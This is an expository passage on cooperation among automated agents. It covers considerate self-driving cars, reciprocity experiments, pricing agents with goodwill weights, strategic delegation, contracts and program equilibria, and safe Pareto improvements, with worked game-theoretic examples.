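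*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as requiring cars to avoid aggressive driving and permitting them to drive assertively. Because assertive driving is optional, a car may be more considerate than the rules require.

If every car on the motorway keeps exactly 40 m from the next, a car merging at the same speed can't have a safe gap both in front and behind until another car makes room. Under RSS, right of way is given, but the rules don't specify who should give it when refusing would only cause delay. An egoistic car could keep its place, while a car with a social value orientation angle of 30° would give up 2 seconds to save the merging car 6 seconds. If refusing would cause a crash, RSS's fifth rule could require even the egoistic car to yield.

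Standards have adopted the general approach of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) more than its formula. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard from 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard they might brake. It doesn't require RSS or set values for these assumptions.

### When self-interest is enough

Automated cars may sometimes help other road users even when they are trained only to benefit themselves. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, simulated a circular road 1 km long with three lanes. Each automated car learned when to change lanes, and its reward was its own speed minus a penalty for each lane change. The researchers tested four traffic densities and three shares of automated cars, and compared the results with traffic in which all cars used the simulator's standard lane-changing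 rules.

Each lane's capacity rose by 90 vehicles an hour when 25% of the cars were automated, by 130 at 50% and by 98 at 75%. The automated cars gradually gathered in their own groups and lanes, which saved space because they could follow each other more closely. The researchers assumed a gap of 1 second between two automated cars, 1.25 seconds for an automated car behind a human driver and 1.5 seconds for a human driver behind any car.

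If automated and human-driven cars alternate along a lane, the average gap is 1.375 seconds, but it falls to about 1.25 seconds if they separate. An automated car that joins others of its kind to go faster therefore leaves more room for everyone, including human drivers. Chen and colleagues estimate that human-driven cars received 65% of the extra road space and automated cars 35%. They suggest that passengers in automated cars may seek less space because they already enjoy benefits such as lower stress, but this can't explain the result because the cars' reward didn't represent stress or any other benefit to passengers.

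The claim that everyone gained also needs qualifying, because Chen and colleagues counted a type of car as no worse off if its average speed fell by 4% or less, a difference of up to 1.5 mph. Human-driven cars slowed by at most 1%, so only the automated cars sometimes lost more. In those cases, an automated car's owner who cared only about speed might have preferred the standard rules.

The result also required more than self-interest. The penalty discouraged weaving between lanes, which disrupts other traffic, so it worked partly as a rule of courtesy. All the automated cars belonged to one company and used the same neural network. The shorter gaps were assumed, and the road had no junctions or slip roads. A self-interested car has no similar reason to slow down so that another car can merge.

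### How driving assistance can weaken reciprocity

The human drivers in these traffic simulations follow fixed rules, but real people adapt to the technology around them. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) studied this adaptation with 300 people who drove small robotic cars over the internet (*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*).

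The participants drove in pairs, starting from opposite ends of a single road. In each of ten rounds, they earned up to $1.50, depending on how quickly they reached the other end. Either driver could swerve off the road to let the other pass, but driving off the road was 75% slower. If neither gave way, they crashed. The fair solution was to take turns giving way.

Some cars had automatic braking, which stopped the car once, when it got close to the other car. Others had automatic steering, which swerved at the last moment. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the percentage of rounds in which one driver gave way, and the percentage in which giving way was part of a pattern of taking turns.

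| Assistance | One gives way, no messages | Taking turns, no messages | Taking turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

Automatic braking gave people time to work out who should go first. Automatic steering removed most of the risk, so people drove straight at each other and let the cars swerve. They also sent fewer messages.

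Suppose two drivers are on a collision course. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 3, a driver who swerves gets 2, and both get 0 if they crash. Without assistance, a driver who expects the other to go straight should swerve. If automatic steering raises what each driver gets when neither swerves from 0 to 2.2, going straight is better whatever the other does. Both drivers then get 2.2, which is less than the average of 2.5 they would get by taking turns to swerve.

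This is not quite the prisoner's dilemma that Shirado and colleagues call it, because if both drivers swerve by choice, each gets only 2, less than if both go straight. In the experiment, drivers with automatic steering lost the habit of taking turns, but the automatic swerve was so quick that they earned more than any other group, including the pairs who took turns. Among pairs who could send messages, average earnings were 65 cents a round with automatic steering and 56 cents with no assistance.

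Participants may still have lost something they valued, since they were more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them, however much they earned. Some also failed to reciprocate when doing so would have earned them more. In cars with both kinds of assistance, the automatic swerve was slow enough to make taking turns the most profitable choice, yet people took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, even with messages.

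In another test, 15 pairs drove five rounds with automatic steering and five without. The pairs didn't give way significantly more often after the steering was switched off, which suggests that the effect can last. But with so few pairs and rounds, the experiment could have missed a gradual recovery.

The researchers also measured SVO from how people drove. Purely self-interested driving, meaning an SVO angle within 2.5° of zero, rose from 13.6% of the time without assistance to 79.3% with automatic steering. People were assigned to the groups at random, so a difference in personality can't explain the increase. An SVO angle estimated from a driver's movements therefore depends heavily on the situation and the car.

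### Whether people will exploit cautious cars

If people know that a car will always give way, they can step in front of it or cut into its lane. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* treats this as a calculation in which a pedestrian in a hurry weighs the time gained by forcing a conflict-avoiding car to stop against breaking a social rule. Other people's behaviour and the threat of a penalty can change that calculation.

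Cars that follow RSS are vulnerable to this too, even if they give no weight to other road users' interests. Suppose someone cuts in front of a car that must keep 40 m away from the vehicle ahead. The car has to drop back about 45 m, including the length of the new vehicle, which delays it by 2.3 seconds at 20 m/s. One such delay hardly matters, but in dense traffic the car could be delayed repeatedly.

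An egoistic car would also wait at the blind crossing, because it would lose 100 in a crash. So making cars less considerate wouldn't stop people from exploiting them, as long as the cars still avoid collisions. It would only stop cars from voluntarily giving up a few seconds.

Evidence that people exploit considerate cars on real roads is limited. *Learn2Drive* (2025) cites work showing that attackers can exploit the prosocial tendencies of automated cars' control systems. Schwarting and colleagues argue that overly cautious driving leaves automated cars vulnerable to aggressive drivers. They also cite an analysis of Californian crashes involving automated cars. Human drivers rear-ended the automated car in 57% of these crashes, often because it behaved unexpectedly. The crashes are a good reason to make automated cars predictable, but they don't show that anyone was taking advantage of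 them.

A car that estimates how cooperative or competitive other drivers are could refuse to yield to the most competitive ones when it is safe to do so. That would save its owner time, but it could also block a driver who seems competitive only because their lane is ending.

### Whether people will buy considerate cars

Surveys suggest that people want automated cars to protect other road users as well as passengers. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) showed a representative sample of Germans pictures of ordinary traffic situations and asked how an automated car should drive. The participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. But their answers had no consequences for them, and people may choose differently when they buy a car and ride in it every day.

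*A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* found that courteous vehicles could also benefit their owners, particularly in heavy traffic. However, much of the benefit may depend on what other people's cars do.

Suppose each owner needs to merge as often as someone else needs to merge in front of them, and that yielding delays a car by 2 seconds while being given a gap saves it 6. If a share p of cars are considerate, the owner of a considerate car gains an average of 6p − 2 seconds per pair of encounters, compared with nobody yielding. This is positive once more than a third of cars are considerate. But the owner of an egoistic car gains 6p seconds, which is 2 seconds more, so each owner is tempted to free-ride, as with sharing sensor data.

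A regulator could remove this advantage by requiring every car to be considerate, but the angle that measures consideration is hard to check. Two companies could both claim 45° while counting different people and different kinds of harm. A minimum following distance is easier to enforce because an inspector can check it from recorded speeds and positions.

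## Whether an owner gains from a cooperative agent

Unless a regulator decides for everyone, each owner of a car or a pricing program chooses an agent's goals without controlling what other owners choose. Whether an owner gains from a cooperative agent depends largely on what the agents it deals with can find out about it.

### How much goodwill it takes

In the two sellers' pricing game, each shop earns 3 if both price high and 1 if both price low. If only one prices low, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose shop X's agent gives the other owner's payoff a weight of w, so it maximises

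X's payoff + w × Y's payoff

If Y prices high, pricing high is worth 3 + 3w to X's agent and pricing low is worth 5, so it prices high when w is above 2/3. If Y prices low, pricing high is worth 5w and pricing low is worth 1 + w, so it prices high when w is above 1/4. So when w is above 2/3, X's agent prices high whatever Y does. A w of 2/3 corresponds to a social value orientation (the angle used for considerate cars) of about 34°.

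If both owners install cooperative agents, each earns 3. If only one does, that owner earns 0 and the other earns 5. If neither does, each earns 1. These are the payoffs of the original game, so choosing an agent is also a prisoner's dilemma, and each owner earns more with a selfish agent whatever the other installs.

A selfish rival can exploit an agent with a moderate weight as much as it could exploit a completely altruistic one. With w between 1/4 and 2/3, the agent undercuts a rival that prices high but keeps its own price high when a rival undercuts it. Two such agents can settle into an equilibrium in which one owner earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

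### Goodwill with conditions

X gains nothing in this game by showing Y's agent that X's agent is kind. A selfish agent prices low whether its opponent is kind or unkind, so knowing which it faces doesn't change its choice.

Making the agent's goodwill conditional does help. A conditional agent prices high only if it recognises that the other agent has the same conditional goals, and otherwise prices low. Two such agents earn 3 each. One paired with a selfish agent earns 1, the same as a selfish agent would earn in its place. If recognition is perfect, the owner loses nothing by installing a conditional agent.

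Recognition is unlikely to be perfect. Say each agent identifies the other's type correctly with probability r and otherwise mistakes it for the opposite type. Against a conditional agent, the average payoffs are

another conditional agent: 1 + 3r − r²

a selfish agent: 5 − 4r

Against a conditional opponent, a conditional agent earns more than a selfish one if the accuracy r is above about 63%. At 90%, it earns 2.89 and a selfish agent earns 1.40. Against a selfish opponent, it earns 0.90 instead of 1 because it sometimes mistakes the opponent for a conditional agent. At 90% accuracy, an owner therefore does better with a conditional agent if there is more than about a 6% chance that the other owner has installed one too.

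The more harmful mistake for a conditional agent is to take a selfish agent for another conditional one. If conditional agents never make that mistake, they lose nothing against selfish agents, and two of them earn more than 1 each on average even if they seldom recognise each other. The owner of a selfish agent would like it to pass for a conditional one, so conditional agents need evidence that is hard to fake.

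People also seem to prefer partners who cooperate conditionally to those who cooperate unconditionally. According to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, language-model agents that acted fairly overcame people's usual reluctance to cooperate with machines, but selfish or altruistic agents did not.

### Which goals would spread

Owners might copy whichever agents have earned the most without working any of this out. Some goals would then spread and others would die out.

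Economists study this process under the name "evolution of preferences". An agent's goals determine what it does, but its true payoff determines how many copies of it exist later. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya asked which outcomes are stable, meaning that a few newcomers with different goals can't upset them. If agents can see each other's goals, a stable outcome has to be efficient, which here means that no pair of agents could earn more on average. Two sellers pricing low is therefore not a stable outcome, because conditional newcomers would earn 3 with each other and no less than anyone else against the selfish majority.

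If agents can't see each other's goals, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in true payoffs, so the sellers price low. Kind agents can't recognize each other, and selfish ones earn more and become more common. Even a small chance of seeing the other agent's goals can make an inefficient equilibrium unstable, for the same reason that rare recognition helps a conditional agent that is never fooled.

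Visible goals don't always favour kindness, though. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, showed that in almost every game a player gains from some distortion of its goals away from its true payoff, because the distortion changes how opponents behave. The useful distortion may be goodwill or spite. (The sellers' game is an exception, since a small weight changes nobody's choice there.)

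### Aggressive on quantity, soft on price

By studying companies, economists worked out when each distortion benefits the owner. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by handing the decision to someone with different incentives. When an owner does this to change how others respond, it is called strategic delegation.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, applied the idea to two firms whose owners care only about profit. Each owner first tells a manager to maximise

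α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue

and the managers, who know each other's instructions, then compete. An α of 1 means pure profit. If α is below 1, the manager treats a unit cost of c as if it were only αc, and so sells more.

When the firms compete on quantity, both owners choose an α below 1. If the firms' costs are equal, their profits are 28% lower than if both owners had asked for profit alone. When the firms compete on price, both owners choose an α above 1, which penalises sales, and prices are higher. Sklivas (1987) reached both results in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*.

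The logic is easier to see if owners choose the weight w directly. Take two firms with no costs. When they compete on quantity, the price is 12 minus their total output, and firm 1's agent does best to produce

(12 − (1 + w)q₂) / 2

where q₂ is its rival's output. When they compete on price, each firm sells 12 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and firm 1's agent does best to charge

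(12 + (1 + w)p₂/2) / 2

where p₂ is its rival's price. If the agents can see each other's weights, each owner's equilibrium choice is −1/3 under quantity competition and +1/3 under price competition. The table gives the two owners' profits, with the owner who changed the weight first.

| | Quantity, weight of −1/3 | Price, weight of +1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither owner changes the weight | 16, 16 | 64, 64 |
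| One owner does | 17.3, 13.0 | 64.3, 66.9 |
| Both owners do | 13.5, 13.5 | 67.5, 67.5 |

A negative weight makes the agent spiteful, meaning it will give up some profit to hurt its rival. Under quantity competition, a spiteful agent produces more, and a rival that expects this produces less to keep the price from falling too far. Each owner therefore gains by installing a spiteful agent, but both lose if both do so, which is another prisoner's dilemma. Customers gain because the price falls from 4 to 3.

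Under price competition, goodwill makes the agent charge more, and a rival that expects this also charges more. An owner does better with a considerate agent, whichever agent the other owner installs. Customers pay 9 instead of 8 and lose 15.5 in surplus, while the firms gain 7 in total.

Fershtman and Judd had practical reasons for tying a manager's pay to the firm's own sales rather than to a rival's profit. A firm knows its own figures better, and rewarding a manager for a competitor's profit could be illegal because it plainly helps the firms collude. They add that each firm wants the other's manager to be cooperative, "but not its own manager". Their result for price competition qualifies this, since there an owner makes its own manager less aggressive so that the rival's manager will be less aggressive too.

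They also found that the distortion disappears as the number of competing firms grows. A monopolist does not gain from it either, so strategic delegation matters mainly in markets with a few sellers.

An owner gains from a cooperative agent only if rivals can see the agent's weight. Suppose both price-setting agents have a weight of 1/3 and charge 9. If one owner could secretly replace its agent with a selfish one, the new agent would charge 8.25 and earn 68.1 instead of 67.5. The other owner can foresee this, so a hidden weight doesn't influence rivals and isn't worth having. Fershtman and Judd expected managers to learn each other's incentives from repeated dealings. Pricing programs interact far more often than managers do, but an owner can change a program's goals overnight, so its past behaviour may be a poor guide to its present goals.

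With suitable contracts, owners can achieve much more than a slightly higher price. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, proved that when everyone knows the agents' contracts, any Pareto optimal outcome can become the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. For the two sellers, one such outcome is that both charge high prices. Contracts can therefore help owners escape a dilemma, but they can also help owners exploit others together.

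### When the other side's gain is the owner's loss

In a zero-sum game, there is no joint gain for a cooperative agent to find. Suppose the owner's payoff is x, so the opponent's is −x. An agent with a weight of w on the opponent maximises

x + w(−x) = (1 − w)x

In a zero-sum game, an owner never gains from an agent that gives weight to its opponent's payoff. If the weight is below 1, the agent ranks outcomes exactly as its owner does, so it plays as a purely selfish agent would. At a weight of 1 it doesn't care who wins, and above 1 it tries to lose.

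In a zero-sum game, an owner should want an agent that plays to win. When the agent is generous, the owner loses as much as the opponent gains. Being seen as generous doesn't help either, because anything a selfish opponent could offer in return would be a loss to itself.

The same is true of the zero-sum part of a mixed-motive game, such as settling the price once a buyer and seller have agreed on everything else.

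### Separating control from cooperation

An owner can do badly because their agent doesn't do what they want or because the agents don't work well together. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) calls the first a problem of control and the second a problem of cooperation.

In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a seafront road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car that has it to itself and 3 to each car if both take it. The seafront road is worth 2 to a car that has it to itself and nothing if both take it. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. This is a failure of cooperation, because they would average 4 if they took turns on the motorway. If a passenger would have preferred the sea view all along, there is also a failure of control.

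Sourbut and colleagues divide each kind of problem into alignment (what the agents want) and capability (how good they are at getting it). This gives four measures, each from 0 to 1.

| | One agent and its owner | The agents together |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | How similarly the agent and its owner rank outcomes | How similarly the agents rank outcomes |
| Capability | How close the agent comes to its best reply to the others | How much of the loss from selfish play the agents avoid |

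To compare two sets of preferences, the researchers list each party's payoffs for all outcomes, subtract the average and scale the list to a length of 1. In their experiments, length is the square root of the sum of squares. If d is the distance between an agent's list and its owner's, then

individual alignment = 1 − d/2

This value is 1 if the two always agree and 0 if they want exactly opposite things. Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary agent that wants the highest total, and gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences. For two agents with equally strong preferences, the formula is the same, except that d is the distance between the two agents.

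In the games at the start, the formula gives a collective alignment of 0.99 for the vehicles at the blind crossing, 0.08 for the two sellers and 0 for the hidden coin. The vehicles' score fits the intuition that their interests hardly conflict. The sellers' score is perhaps surprisingly low, given that both can triple their earnings.

The formula also measures how much less loyal a cooperative agent is to its owner. If both sellers' agents put a weight of 0.7 on the other owner, their alignment with each other rises from 0.08 to 0.62, while each one's alignment with its own owner falls from 1 to 0.62. Yet each owner earns 3, instead of the 1 they would earn with perfectly loyal agents.

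Owners can also get the high payoff with fully loyal agents if the agents are better at cooperating, for example because they can make binding promises. For agents that make no individual mistakes, collective capability is the share they close of the gap between the average payoff in the worst equilibrium and the best possible average. For the two sellers, this is the same calculation as the profit index for pricing programs, so a cartel that earned the highest possible joint profit would score 100%.

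Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the owners' average payoff can fall short of the best one. If the agents' payoffs are on the same scale as their owners' and length is measured as above, the shortfall is at most

(4/n) × Σ s(1 − individual alignment) + L + (1 − collective capability) × G

Here n is the number of owners, s is the strength of each owner's preferences, L is the loss that the agents' individual mistakes can cause, and G is the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best average. For two loyal, faultless sellers who cannot cooperate, the first two terms are zero and the third is 2, which is exactly what each seller loses.

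The mistakes term can be large. The researchers show that in some games very small errors by each agent can destroy nearly everything the owners could have gained.

They also generated random games with about ten outcomes each and varied one measure at a time, holding the others at 0.9. Each setting had 25 games. The owners' average payoff rose with all four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Low collective alignment limited what the owners could get even when the other measures were nearly ideal. The general pattern also held in games with up to a thousand outcomes.

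Random games aren't a sample of real ones, so the relative importance of alignment may not carry over to roads or markets. The measure is also an average, so it doesn't show which owner gains. If one seller installs a kind agent and the other a selfish one, they earn 0 and 5, an average of 2.5. Two selfish agents average 1, so this is a big improvement by that measure, even though the owner of the kind agent earns nothing. Sourbut and colleagues also leave aside how owners respond to each other's choice of agent, and those responses make the choice a dilemma.

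### What people choose in advance

Owners may not be as selfish as the theory assumes. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) reports five experiments with 1,225 volunteers. Those who programmed a self-driving car in advance cooperated more than those who made the same choices from moment to moment.

*Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2019) reports that people make less selfish decisions when they program a machine in advance. The researchers had expected the opposite, because earlier work on human intermediaries suggested that acting through a representative makes people more selfish. Their explanation is that someone writing instructions thinks less about the immediate reward and more about broader goals.

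In *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, Carne describes participants choosing whether to run the car's air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off for the sake of the environment. The cooperative effect of programming didn't depend on how prosocial participants were to begin with, and it persisted when they could reprogram the car along the way. It also appeared in an abstract dilemma with no cars. When participants could see how others behaved, they adjusted their programs in response, so at least some of their cooperation was conditional.

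In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues report a similar effect in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared risk. People cooperated more, and their groups succeeded more often, when an artificial agent played for them. The improvement was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. Participants also wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people would. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment, because a person who has handed over the decision can't give in to temptation halfway through.

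These experiments show that people are willing to choose cooperative agents, but not that they gain from it. An owner who leaves the air conditioning off still does worse than one who runs it while everyone else leaves it off. The stakes were also small, only a bit of comfort. When lives are at stake, de Melo points out in the institute's announcement, people want other people's cars to save as many lives as possible but their own car to protect the driver.

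De Melo and colleagues studied decisions by owners, but in practice owners may not program their cars. Carmakers and governments may have a large influence on how the cars behave. A carmaker that sells to both owners in an encounter has some reason to want its cars to cooperate, but it also wants each buyer to believe that the car will put that buyer's interests first.

### What a loyal agent may give away

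Lawyers and estate agents owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which is a duty to act for the client's benefit, and not for their own or anyone else's, in matters connected with the job. Software has no legal duties, so any such duty falls on the firm that makes or runs it. Loyalty is still a reasonable standard for a software agent, because owners have little reason to use an agent they can't count on to take their side.

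A weight on other people's payoffs breaches this standard if somebody adds it without the owner's knowledge. If a shopkeeper's pricing program secretly put a weight of 0.7 on the payoff of the shop across the road, the shopkeeper would earn 0 against a selfish rival and might never find out why. If the shopkeeper chose the weight, fully understanding what it does, the agent is carrying out the shopkeeper's wishes. The same is true for someone who knowingly buys a considerate car.

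The owner's consent doesn't make the arrangement acceptable to everyone else. Two pricing agents with weights above 2/3 could be doing exactly what their owners want, and customers would still pay the higher price. Similarly, a passenger in a hurry can't reasonably expect even a loyal car to risk pedestrians' lives.

An agent can cooperate in some ways, such as by being honest, without putting any weight on the other side's payoff. American lawyers may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side, and this isn't generally considered disloyal to their clients. An honest agent can still withhold information. A trader's agent doesn't have to reveal its forecast, and a seller's agent can refuse to name its lowest price.

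However, honesty can cost the owner money. Suppose a seller would accept 100 for a machine, and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be 120 or 140. The two agents state their limits and split the difference. If both are honest, the seller and the buyer each gain 15 on average. If the seller's agent falsely claims a limit of 130 and the buyer's agent believes it, the sale falls through half the time, but the seller's average gain still rises to 17.5, while the buyer's falls to 2.5.

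A selling agent's lie helps its owner only if the buyer believes it. Once buyers learn that sellers' agents lie, they discount what the agents claim, and honest sellers lose sales too. An agent with a known record of honesty can therefore be worth more to its owner than a skilled liar. An owner who sells once and disappears doesn't benefit from such a record, so the case for honesty there has to rest on the buyer's interests or on the law.

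Another cooperative trait is never accepting a loss just to make the other side worse off. In most dealings this benefits the owner, who avoids that loss. The exception is when firms compete on quantity and the rival can see that an agent is spiteful. In that case, if the rival's agent is selfish, an owner whose agent refuses to be spiteful earns a profit of 16 instead of 17.3. Customers would also prefer the spiteful agent here.

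The cooperative trait easiest to reconcile with loyalty to an owner is a readiness to look for joint gains. If a seller doesn't care whether delivery is on Tuesday or Thursday, but Tuesday is worth 10 more to the buyer, a good selling agent finds this out and offers Tuesday. It can ask for part of the 10 in return, or at least give the buyer a reason to come back. This only requires the agent to prefer, among outcomes equally good for its owner, the one that is better for the other side. The agent should exclude gains taken from people who have no say in the deal, since an agent told only to look for joint gains with a rival shop would soon find that both shops could profit by charging customers more.

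## Agreements that agents can rely on

An agent that gives no weight to anyone else's payoff can still cooperate if breaking an agreement would leave its owner worse off. The agreement then takes the place of goodwill, and neither side needs to know the goals of the other's agent.

### A contract with a penalty

Suppose two taxi fleets could send each other raw sensor data, and the payoffs are the same as in the two sellers' prisoner's dilemma, where sending data corresponds to pricing high. Each fleet gets 3 if both send data and 1 if neither does. Without an agreement, neither fleet will send its data.

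Now the fleets sign a contract under which a fleet that withholds its data pays a penalty of f to a road-safety charity.

| | B sends | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − f |
| **A withholds** | 5 − f, 0 | 1 − f, 1 − f |

Fleet A does better by sending if the penalty f is above 2 when B sends, or above 1 when B withholds. A penalty above 2 therefore makes sending each fleet's best choice whatever the other does, so both send and neither is penalized.

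A penalty that is too small can leave one fleet worse off than no penalty would. When the penalty f is 1.5, a fleet does best to withhold if the other sends and to send if the other withholds. In one equilibrium, A sends and gets 0, less than the 1 it would have had without the contract, while B withholds and keeps 3.5 after paying the penalty.

Someone has to notice a breach before it can be penalised, which is hard if a fleet can secretly send blurred or outdated images. If the fleets catch only half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 4. If they also wrongly penalise an honest fleet one time in ten, it has to exceed 5, because cheating then raises a fleet's chance of being penalised only from 10% to 50%.

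Someone also has to collect the money. A court can do this, or the fleets can leave a deposit with a third party in advance. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that bare promises between AI agents may be worth little, because anyone can start an agent or shut it down, so it may have no lasting reputation to lose.

Finally, both fleets have to agree on how to divide the gain. A could refuse to sign unless B pays it 1.5, which would leave A with 4.5 and B with 1.5. B would still do better than without a contract. But B can make the same demand of A, and if neither gives in, they may not sign a contract.

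### Programs that read each other

Two owners can also do without a penalty if each agent can read the other's code before it acts. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined owners who each submit a program to a computer that runs both. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that another program can read. Each owner can therefore submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

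If both fleets submit this program, the texts match, so both send their data and each gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program withholds, and A gets at most 1. Neither owner gains by switching programs, so this is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which owners choose programs. Two programs that always withhold are also in equilibrium, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

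*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the program in Tennenholtz's article back to 1984, before the article was published. Researchers now call the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with copies of itself.

CliqueBot is brittle because one extra space in the file makes two programs different, and each then does not cooperate with the other. If two engineers wrote the same rule independently, both fleets would almost certainly withhold, so the owners have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

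One repair is for a program to look for a proof of what the other program will do instead of comparing texts. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a program called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). It searches all proofs up to some length and cooperates if one shows that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. No other program can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

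When two DupocBots meet, they cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough, as Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022. This result is not obvious, because each bot cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will, so it might seem that both would find no proof and defect.

The reason comes from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove that much, so by the theorem it can prove the statement, and both searches succeed. (The full argument needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.)

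The other repair is to run the opponent's program and copy what it does. Two programs that simulate each other would never finish, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a version that cooperates with a small probability ε and simulates the opponent the rest of the time. Eventually one program in the chain of simulations cooperates without simulating, and the others copy it. With ε at 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average. A fleet that always withholds gets 1.2 against this program, compared with 3 for a fleet that cooperates.

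The trick can fail with three players because each program simulates two others, which each simulate two more, so the simulations can multiply faster than they end.

Simulation requires only running the other program, not understanding it. This matters for language models because nobody can work out their behaviour by inspecting their billions of parameters. Both repairs still require an owner to hand over a working copy of its agent, and the other side has to be sure that this copy is the one that will act. Companies that won't publish crash records for fear of revealing their designs seem unlikely to agree to that.

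### Too many possible agreements

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, treat programs, contracts, lawyers and newspaper advertisements as ways to make a commitment that depends on the other side's commitment. In one example, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If the lawyers know each other's type, hiring a flexible one is never worse than the alternatives, so both spouses can hire one and settle amicably.

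Conditional commitments can also contradict each other. Suppose two shops advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both promises, since each would have to be $50 below the other. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment respond to the text of the other shop's advertisement rather than to the resulting price. They also let each player play the original game without committing.

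They then prove that, with a suitable set of commitment devices, the players in a two-player game can reach in equilibrium any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them at least its floor. A player's floor is the lowest payoff that the other player can force on it.

Tennenholtz had proved something similar, but his programs randomise separately, which can waste part of the gain. Suppose two firms want the same contract. If both fight for it, each gets 2. If one gives up, it gets 0 and the other gets 10. If both give up, both get 0. When each firm randomises separately, the best equal result is an average of 3.125 each. If they toss a coin to decide who gives up, each averages 5. If they don't trust a coin, each can secretly pick 0 or 1, and the first firm wins if the numbers match. As long as one firm picks at random, the other can't shift the odds.

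The result solves the prisoner's dilemma but leaves the owners with a bargaining problem. Each fleet can guarantee itself a payoff of 1, and the possible equilibria include 3 each, as well as 4.33 for A and 1 for B, or the reverse. A can write a program that cooperates only with programs that accept its preferred split, and B can do the same. If both do, each gets 1.

### Agreeing without predicting the outcome

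The fleets at least agree on what would happen without a deal, so both can see that 3 is an improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that parties often don't agree on this. Their main example is based on Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

Suppose two delivery firms' agents want the same loading bay. If both insist, they block each other and each loses 9. If one insists and the other yields, the one that insists gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both yield, each gets 3. Tossing a coin over who yields would give each firm 3 on average. But a firm that expects its rival to yield will refuse the coin toss, because it expects to get 5 by insisting. Even a firm that doesn't expect its rival to yield has a reason to claim that it does.

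Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed what they called a safe Pareto improvement in 2022. The owners jointly change their agents' instructions so that every owner does at least as well as under the original instructions, however the agents would have played, so nobody has to predict how they would have played.

In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, one player has an extra option. Suppose firm B can leave the site, which gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never choose to leave, since yielding always gives it at least 1. The option is useful because its total payoff of 8 is the highest in the game.

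The firms now have their agents announce "insist" or "yield" at the same time. These words have no direct effect, but the firms have bound themselves to act on them as follows.

| Announcements (A, B) | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insist, insist | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both insist with probability 5/12, otherwise both yield |
| Insist, yield | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B leaves and A pays it 3 |
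| Yield, insist | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B leaves and A pays it 5 |
| Yield, yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B leaves and A pays it 4 |

Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5. None is lower than the payoff it replaces, and most are higher. The agents still face the same choice, with payoffs on a different scale. In both games, an agent does better by insisting if it thinks there is less than a one in six chance that the other will insist.

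Reducing the loss from a clash wouldn't be enough. If the firms only changed −9 to −2, insisting would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the other agent insists is below 40%. In the equilibrium where both agents randomise, each firm's average payoff would fall from 2.67 to 2.2, because the agents would clash much more often. Under the full scheme it rises to 3.83. Drivers in the robot-car experiment similarly stopped giving way once automatic steering removed the threat of a collision.

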